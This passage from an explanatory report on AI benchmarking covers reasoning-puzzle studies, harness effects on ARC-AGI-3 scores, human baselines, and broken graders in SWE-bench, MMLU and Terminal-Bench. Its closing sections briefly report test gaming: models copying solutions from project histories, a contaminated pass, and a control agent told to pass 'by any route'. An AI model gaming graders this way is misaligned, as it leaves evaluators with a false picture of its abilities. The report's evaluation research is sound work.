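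The formula shows that a constant error rate can produce a collapse, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a constant rate. If "almost every time" at five disks means 95%, the model gets about 99.8% of moves right, and at that accuracy it would solve eight disks about 66% of the time. It almost never did. A first error around move 40 or 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move, roughly ten times the rate at five disks. The model also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. A constant error rate would put the first error at about the same move in both.

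So the model got worse at individual moves as the puzzle grew. It may have lost track of the disks in a long text, built on an earlier mistake, or listed moves without working them out. Any of these would produce a similar curve. Lawsen also objects that the formula does not account for a model noticing and correcting its own mistakes.

### Shorter answers, same failure

Asking for fewer moves at a time is one way to test the output-limit explanation. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave the model the current position, asked for the next few moves, and started the next request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks.

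Gemini still failed consistently from around eight disks. It also wrote less per request on the puzzles it could not solve, although no request called for a long answer. This is good evidence that the output limit did not cause the failures, at least for this model. Compounding errors remain a possible cause, because splitting 255 moves into short pieces doesn't reduce the number that have to be right. The sample is also small, since a model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten trials about one time in twenty.

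The team then had two copies of the model take turns, which made things worse. The pair struggled with four or more disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) reports similar loops when software kept track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time, and the software blocked illegal moves and reported each new position. The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, so remembering where the disks were can't have been the only problem. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact numbers of disks at which the models failed mean little.

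The River Crossing results from Madrid were very different from Apple's. A puzzle is solvable if the boat holds at least four people, or if the number of pairs is at most one less than twice the boat's capacity. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with the puzzles that used a boat for two, the type Apple used in its 11-crossing argument. The failure Apple found on those puzzles is therefore evidence about the models it tested, not about reasoning models in general.

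The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the boat has four seats. One actor and their agent can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs over one at a time. Every actor is always with their own agent, so the rule is never broken. This takes 197 crossings and no planning after the first. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a three-seat boat. Five is the most pairs that boat can get across, and very few sequences of crossings work.

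### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, a team led by Cognizant AI Lab reported a complete solution for 20 disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, MAKER, which made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

1. Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the rules, the current position, the previous move and the alternating method described above. The model returns the next move and the new position.
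2. The software throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. In testing, errors rose from around one in a thousand to about one in ten once a reply passed roughly 700 tokens, usually because the model was going round in circles.
3. The software keeps asking the same question until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It then passes that answer's position on to the next call.

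Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion times. Over a million moves, that gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution. Without voting, the same model would have practically no chance. If p were only 99%, a lead of three would succeed about 34% of the time, but a lead of four would succeed 99% of the time.

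The errors were nearly independent. When the team tested the chosen model twice on 10,000 random moves, it got no move wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers the team published, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one.

The system deserves the credit for going from about 99.9% accuracy per move to a million correct moves in a row. People chose the method, split the task into single moves and wrote the software that counted the votes. The model applied a two-line rule to the position it was given, and it was good at this before anyone added voting. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is coming up with a plan, from execution, which is following it, and they set out to test only execution. They add that the method in the prompt is the one models most often propose when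 nobody supplies one.

The result shows that a system built on a language model can carry out a million dependent steps. It doesn't show that a model can do so in a single answer, which is closer to what Shojaee and colleagues tested. A stronger model failed at eight disks in the Madrid experiment, but MAKER differed from that experiment in the size of each step, the supplied method, the voting and the discarded replies all at once, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered most.

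### Where voting fails

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this holds for the Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini an efficient method and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

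On such a move, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60%, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one 23% of the time, and voting until one leads by ten picks it 2% of the time. With this kind of voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side and 16% with 12. The 12-checker puzzle takes 168 moves, so voting usually failed on a puzzle thousands of times shorter than the one MAKER had solved.

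When the model made an error, it had usually picked the right move but copied the board wrongly, dropping one R from a long row of Rs. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra B. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol, and Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, though they did not test it. If they are right, part of what looked like a limit on reasoning in this puzzle came from how the researchers wrote down the board.

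The researchers' own remedy had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate on puzzles with 12 checkers a side from 16% to 56%, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 a side. GPT-5.2, released in 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments, so the sizes at which models failed shouldn't be treated as limits for the models of late 2026.

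### Three scales of difficulty

"Harder" meant at least three things in this dispute. A puzzle can require more moves, more search among possible moves, or a longer written answer.

| Task | Moves | Search, for a solver who knows a method | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | None | Every move |
| Hanoi, 15 disks, as a program | 32,767 | None | A short program |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | Some | Every crossing |
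| River Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for 4 | 197 | None | Every crossing |

Shojaee and colleagues measured complexity by the number of moves. This measure tracks difficulty within one puzzle, where accuracy fell as the solutions got longer, but not between puzzles. Some models succeeded more than half the time on Hanoi puzzles of about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles of about ten. Lawsen thinks the number of choices explains the difference, since the Tower of Hanoi needs almost no thought per move.

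That is true only for a solver who knows the method. As Su and colleagues point out, every Hanoi position offers two or three legal moves, and a solver without the method has to search among them. Search doesn't fully explain the River Crossing failures either. Three pairs and a boat can be arranged in at most 128 ways, many of them against the rules, while eight disks can be arranged in 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training. If so, familiarity is a fourth scale, which outsiders can't determine from the puzzle itself.

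The wording of a task can also change how much search it needs. Lawsen quotes a Blocks World prompt that asked for the minimum sequence of moves. Finding a valid sequence is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, meaning no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows. The simulator accepted any valid sequence, so a model that took the prompt literally was working on a much harder problem than the one the researchers graded. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

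An evaluator can find out which kind of difficulty makes a model fail by changing one kind and keeping the others as steady as possible. Asking for the same 255 moves in short batches instead of one list shortens each answer. In the river-crossing puzzle, giving five pairs a boat that holds four people instead of three removes most of the search without changing the number of people. A larger puzzle changes several kinds of difficulty at once, so a failure on it is hard to interpret.

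## ARC-AGI: one model, two scores and a human baseline

MAKER owed its million correct moves largely to the software around the model, known as a harness. The harness also made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, published Astra's results on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. What score counts as human level is also disputed. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, yet its testers failed more than half the time on the public ones.

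### What a player has to do

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover by trying things that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels, of which the first is easy and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

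Players score points for using few actions. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model completes it in a actions, then

level score = (h ÷ a)²

A model that takes 20 actions to complete a level where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for that level. A model that beats the baseline can get up to 115%, which can offset a weaker level in the same game. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. Levels are weighted by their number, so the third counts three times as much as the first. A model that completes only the first four levels of a six-level game can get at most 48% for the game.

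A score of 62.7% therefore does not mean that the model won 62.7% of the games. A model would score about 63% if it completed every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or if it matched the baseline in 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest. Astra's result is probably closer to the second case, because ARC Prize found that the best models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game.

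### What the two harnesses supply

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model can write notes in its replies and carry them forward, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which shortens the history when it gets too long. Both scores come from 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish but must send to the companies' servers during a test.

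| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for its 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness's 62.7% run. Small differences in the table mean little because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, without averaging. The 99.9% score is also the best of six effort settings.

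OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI pointed out that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex use these settings.

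### Which question each score answers

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between models because every model gets the same interface. It also had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. A score like that 97.1% mostly measures how well people prepared the software for that game.

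The adapter is different because its features were not made for ARC-AGI-3 and any paying developer can use them. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this distinction in July. He saw "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as they reported the settings and cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

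The 62.7% score is for ranking Astra against other models under equal conditions, where Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The 99.9% score shows what a developer can get from Astra with OpenAI's own memory features turned on. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score to claim that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning that there was no room left to improve. That is true of Astra with the adapter. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), since the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

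Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. The closest match for Astra's 99.9% is Sol's 38.3%, although that run used the public games. Astra is far ahead in both comparisons. The order of Sol and Opus 5 is less certain. Opus 5 easily beat Sol in the official harness, but Sol's 38.3% is higher than Opus 5's 30.2%. Those two scores don't establish which model is better, because the games differed and Opus 5 could also improve with help. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

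The same test conditions can also disadvantage some models more than others, just as they affected people and models unequally in the grammar tests. A model trained to rely on stored reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning. The Standard score is still useful for comparing models through one interface.

Both scores have also been reported with different values. The Next Web reports that Chollet gave the Standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%. OpenAI's draft for the press gave 98.6%, while the announcement gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both numbers, at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to a better run rather than corrected an error.

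### How much settings move other scores

The effect is usually smaller than 37 points. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and the score of the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Prompts mattered less on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with 198 questions. Different prompts and randomness settings gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss average scores between 74% and 80%, a range that could be due to chance.

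For open models, Epoch AI found that the API provider, the company whose servers run the model, had the biggest influence on scores. It sent the same questions to the same models through several providers. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, and some rejected requests because there were too many. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining errors as wrong answers, which it would not normally do when publishing a score. In one case, the reasoning effort setting never reached the provider, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

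Even the format of the request can affect a score. Epoch AI cites a claim by the developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher through MiniMax's interface than through the standard one on tau-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays the user. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly low score should read some of the raw answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

Epoch AI's advice fits the two Astra scores well. Epoch considers a standard harness good enough for comparing models, but thinks anyone trying to find the limit of what AI can do has to use the leading products. However, tuning a harness for each model can turn into tuning it for the test.

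### Sixty per cent or all of them

The human baseline was already ambiguous in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark, which uses static puzzles in the same coloured-grid format as ConceptARC. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the average person scored 60%, yet at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts.

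Both figures can be right because different people fail on different puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. That is well above human level if the standard is the average tester, but below it if the standard is every puzzle that someone in the group could solve.

### What "humans solve 100%" means for ARC-AGI-3

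ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt, though they could restart the current level, and staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level.

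So the way ARC Prize chose the games guaranteed the 100%. It tried 414 candidates and revised or dropped those that too few people could finish. Two finishers out of ten is also a fairly low bar. A game passes 99.8% of the time if each person has a 60% chance of finishing it, and still passes 62% of the time if each has only a 20% chance.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for individual games. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. One game had 54 of those attempts, and if every game is counted equally, the average is 45%. All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester would score 48% under the benchmark's formula. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is plausible given these completion rates,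 because the formula also gives credit for unfinished games.

*momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, called the launch slogan, 100% for people and under 1% for AI, "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had picked its measure to get the result. The complaint is partly right, because the slogan used different measures for the two groups. The figure for people was the share of games that at least two people could finish, while the figure for AI was an efficiency score. But ARC Prize had stated its rule openly, and the gap was real. On the same formula, the best model at launch scored 0.5% and the average tester scored roughly 48%.

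The human average, like a model's score, measures performance and can understate capability. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, long before the time limit, so some people probably gave up on games they could have finished.

A panel of ten is also closer to pass@k than to a single attempt. To match the panel, an evaluator could run a model ten times and count a game as solved if at least two runs finish it. ARC Prize gives a model one run, which is closer to testing one average person.

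### One score, several verdicts

| Model score | Against the average tester | Against the 100% standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, ARC-AGI-2: 90.4% | Above (60%) | Below |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Standard: 62.7% | Probably above (about 48%) | Below |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter: 99.9% | Above (about 48%) | Practically equal |

The second row includes "probably" because the 48% comes from the public games and Astra's score from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private set. If the policy is right, the average tester would score above 48% on the games Astra played, and Astra's lead in the Standard harness would shrink or disappear.

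The benchmarks also define 100% differently. On ARC-AGI-2 it means solving every puzzle, while on ARC-AGI-3 it means completing every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it. That median excludes people who got stuck, so on the last level of a hard game the baseline may come from two people out of 14.

In April 2026, ARC Prize changed this baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. The old baseline gave too much weight to lucky early choices. Suppose the second-best player took 20 actions, the median player 30 and the model 40. The change raises the model's score for the level from 25% to 56%, even though the model made the same moves. In practice the change added only about half a percentage point, presumably because the models of the time completed so few levels.

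ARC Prize based its own claim of human parity on action counts. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A typical person who completed a level would beat that median only about half the time. This is strong evidence that Astra with the adapter learns these games more efficiently than most people.

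Familiarity could explain part of it. The human testers were seeing each game for the first time, while companies have been able to study the format since ARC Prize released a preview in 2025. ARC Prize suspects that familiarity also inflated scores on the older versions, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used their number code for colours without being given it. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. This is consistent with Opus 5 having trained on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't prove it. People also bring experience from other video games.

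Later results have made the choice of human baseline less important. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, again only with a provider adapter. The winner of the separate prize competition scored 72.56%, but teams there enter systems built for the benchmark, so that score doesn't belong in a ranking with either of Astra's.

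## Coding tasks and answer keys: when the grader is wrong

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a player either completes a level or doesn't, but most benchmarks need a separate grader, and graders contain mistakes. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes a small one, a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00". Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles were a larger mistake, since no answer could score. Graders also pass work that nobody would want to use, which is harder to notice because few people complain about a pass.

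### How SWE-bench marks a patch

SWE-bench (2023) is a set of real software repairs from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each item, somebody had reported a problem, called an issue, and a developer had fixed it with a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before merging it into the shared code. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or set of edits.

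The grader then runs two groups of tests. The first group, which failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, checks whether the patch solves the issue. The second group, which passed both before and after the fix, checks whether the patch broke anything else. The model is never shown the tests, and its patch must pass all of them for the item to count as solved.

This method's weakness is that developers wrote the tests to check their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue about a setting called "copy" that the software ignored. To pass, a patch had to give a warning in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't read. OpenAI therefore had 93 programmers screen 1,699 items, three to each item, and dropped any item that even one of the three seriously objected to. The programmers flagged 61.1% of the items for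 tests that might reject valid solutions. The 500 items it kept became SWE-bench Verified, on which GPT-4o scored 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original set.

In that screening, programmers mainly looked for tests that were too strict. They had only a free-text box for reporting tests they thought were too easy to pass.

### Passing the tests and failing the review

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI-written patches that pass the tests. Two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one. Even after METR corrected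 for the reviewers' strictness, about half of the passing patches were unfit to merge.

For the correction, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that 68% as a perfect score and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60 of 100 issues and the maintainers would merge 20 of them. The corrected figure is 20 ÷ 0.68, or about 29, still less than half of 60. Across the five models, the corrected figures averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 35 points without the correction.

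Dividing in this way assumes that maintainers turn down good patches by models as often as good patches by people. It also relies on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected figure in the illustration between 25 and 37. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human patches, which would make the models look worse than they should. None of this is enough to close the gap. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

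The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the issue or breaking other code, and others only for poor style. Progress therefore looks different depending on the grader. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose. But on many issues where the older model's patch failed the tests, the newer model's patch failed only on code quality, so the newer model was writing more code that worked. METR also found that the merge rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, by about 10 points a year. It considers this weak evidence because the difference mostly disappears when the sample includes only models that were the best of their time.

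METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise it after a reviewer's comments, as human developers usually can. METR also expects that better prompts would fix many of the style problems. The study does show, however, that a 60% benchmark score doesn't mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's issues without further help.

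### What the tests leave out

METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study published in August 2025, looked more closely at what was wrong with such patches. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, four of which had passed, and judged that none was mergeable as it stood.

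| Problem | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

The two columns are much alike except in the top row. Passing the tests indicated that the code worked, but gave very little information about whether the agent had documented it or written it clearly. Four patches are far too few for the percentages to mean much, though, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

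One solution that METR published contains such a flaw, which no test could detect. The task was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's code adds one to a count and then checks whether the count is zero, which it can never be. The check doesn't change the function's output, but a maintainer would want it removed.

METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of the passing patches mergeable. The original developers spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. By those rough figures, the agent saved some work, even though a strict reviewer would have given it zero out of 15. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and someone writing a script for private use might have accepted at least three of the four passing patches.

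### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising, with the best going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

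In 35.5% of the audited items, the tests required details of the code that the issue didn't mention. In one issue, a user asked that a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The test file begins by importing a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. If a patch does everything the user wanted but gives its function another name, the test file crashes on that import.

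In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the item didn't describe. In one case, a developer had fixed three problems with a mathematical function in a single pull request. The item described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed the described problem and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the items OpenAI audited. OpenAI picked items that a good model kept failing, and broken items are more likely than sound ones to end up in that group. It found 82 flawed items, about 16% of the full 500, and the items it didn't audit may include more. Epoch AI had separately estimated that 5% to 10% of the items were invalid.

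In METR's own check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch wrongly rejected on only one issue. That looks more favourable to the tests, but METR counted only valid patches that had actually been rejected, while OpenAI looked for tests that could reject one. METR's check would therefore miss bad tests when the model's patch was also bad, which can easily happen. Also, 27 issues from three projects are too few to rule out a rate of nearly one in five.

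Flawed items can also produce implausible passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the issue did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project in question, had added edit_only in about version 4.1 or 4.2. The model had evidently been trained on the later version of the software, and this contamination gave it the missing requirement. A reader of the scores would have credited it with solving a very hard problem. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

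### One space or two

Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Five software engineers separately reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

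In one task, the model must write code that prints the entries of a table of contents. The marking goes as follows, with ␣ standing for a space.

1. The instructions give `␣| Chapter 1 | 1` as an example of correct output, with one space before the bar.
2. The model writes code that prints exactly this.
3. The hidden test compares the output with `␣␣| Chapter 1 | 1`, which has two spaces.
4. The two lines differ by one character, so the test fails, and the model gets no credit for the task.

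A careful model fails here because it followed the instructions. A model could pass by ignoring the example or remembering the project's original code, neither of which the task was meant to measure.

A model can pass some tasks that reviewers judged broken. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failed tasks. The model with that score must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's researcher judged broken, and at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers thought this was the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and the researcher put it at 4.1%.

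The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* warned about the benchmark the day after OpenAI first recommended it. The post describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help, in which lenient tests were the most common problem. One task asked for a website to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the requested feature. Another task's tests would fail a correct program. They came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" behaved exactly like "is one of", so they required the answer "false" for a value that was not on the list. A commenter who had audited the entire set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, somewhat below OpenAI's figure.

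OpenAI stood to gain from the test's retirement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. When the analysis firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents, Codex's score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Claude Code running Opus 4.8. But Artificial Analysis had made that change in June, before OpenAI's audit, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. People outside OpenAI did the forum audits, and anyone can compare the one-space instruction with the two-space test. The flaws are real, but OpenAI's interest is a reason to be careful with the exact percentage, which depends on what its reviewers called broken.

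The errors an audit finds also depend on which results it reviews. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from items that a model kept failing, so it was bound to find mostly errors that had lowered models' scores. METR reviewed mostly patches that had passed, and found mostly errors that had raised scores. Someone who read only one of these studies would conclude that the benchmark was biased in one direction. To estimate the net error, an evaluator would have to sample passes and failures at random and review both by the same standard.

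### When every model disagrees with the answer key

Answer keys can also be wrong on multiple-choice tests, even though the grader only has to compare letters. MMLU is a widely used test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an expert review of part of the test, estimated that 6.49% of the questions contained an error, such as a wrong key or an unclear question. In virology, the review found errors in 57% of the questions it covered.

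EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a preprint of 1 December 2026 in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to find wrong answer keys. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The earlier expert review had already caught 34 of the errors, and the preprint added 29 more.

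One question is about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall, but all 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models are right. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. If the system costs $500, consumption and imports both rise by $500, so net exports fall by $500 and GDP doesn't change.

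The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63 questions. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose a third answer. Marking those 61 correct answers wrong lowered each model's score by about 1.1 percentage points. That matters little when scores are around 70%, but near the top of the scale it can account for a good part of the remaining apparent failures. These grading errors can't change the ranking of the 12 models because they lower every score by the same amount.

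Models can all agree and still be wrong, especially on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight answers all agreed. By the official keys, 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three ordinary medical tests, and 79% were wrong on a test of expert-level questions. Some of those keys may be wrong too, but surely not most of them. When every model rejects the key on an old test that models find easy, it is reasonable to suspect the key, because shared mistakes are rare on such tests. The same disagreement is weaker evidence against the key on a very hard test, where shared mistakes are common.

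Agreement among 12 models is also weaker evidence than agreement among 12 people answering independently, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which used questions about images, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% or 27% expected by chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) therefore treats unanimous disagreement with a key as a reason to review the question, not as evidence of an error. Its researchers checked three suspicious science questions by hand and found independent evidence of a wrong key for only one.

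Reviewing only the questions where all 12 models disagree with the key also misses many errors. The earlier experts had already corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those, so this method would have missed the other 51.

*From Small to Large* (2026) used a more careful procedure on a medical test. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 answer keys without seeing any model's answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published keys, re-examined all 136 objections and upheld 125. On 94 of the 612 questions, all 12 models had been marked wrong and at least eight had given the same answer. The reviewer upheld objections to 59 of those 94 keys, or 63%, well below the 91% in the MMLU study. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and hardly changed the ranking. Because the audit relied on a model's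 judgement, it may have missed errors that the models share.

### Tasks that no model solved

Benchmark builders like tasks that every model fails, because such tasks leave room for progress. But a broken task also produces a score of zero. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the hard tasks from the broken ones in the records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a computer with files, tools and a command line. On 125 of the 639 scored tasks, no agent had ever passed honestly.

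The records included three kinds of control run. The first gave the grader the task author's reference solution, the second gave it an empty solution, which it should reject, and the third used an agent that was told to pass by any route it could find. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used these runs and the agents' logs to run each of the 125 tasks through a series of checks, and gave each task the first label that fit.

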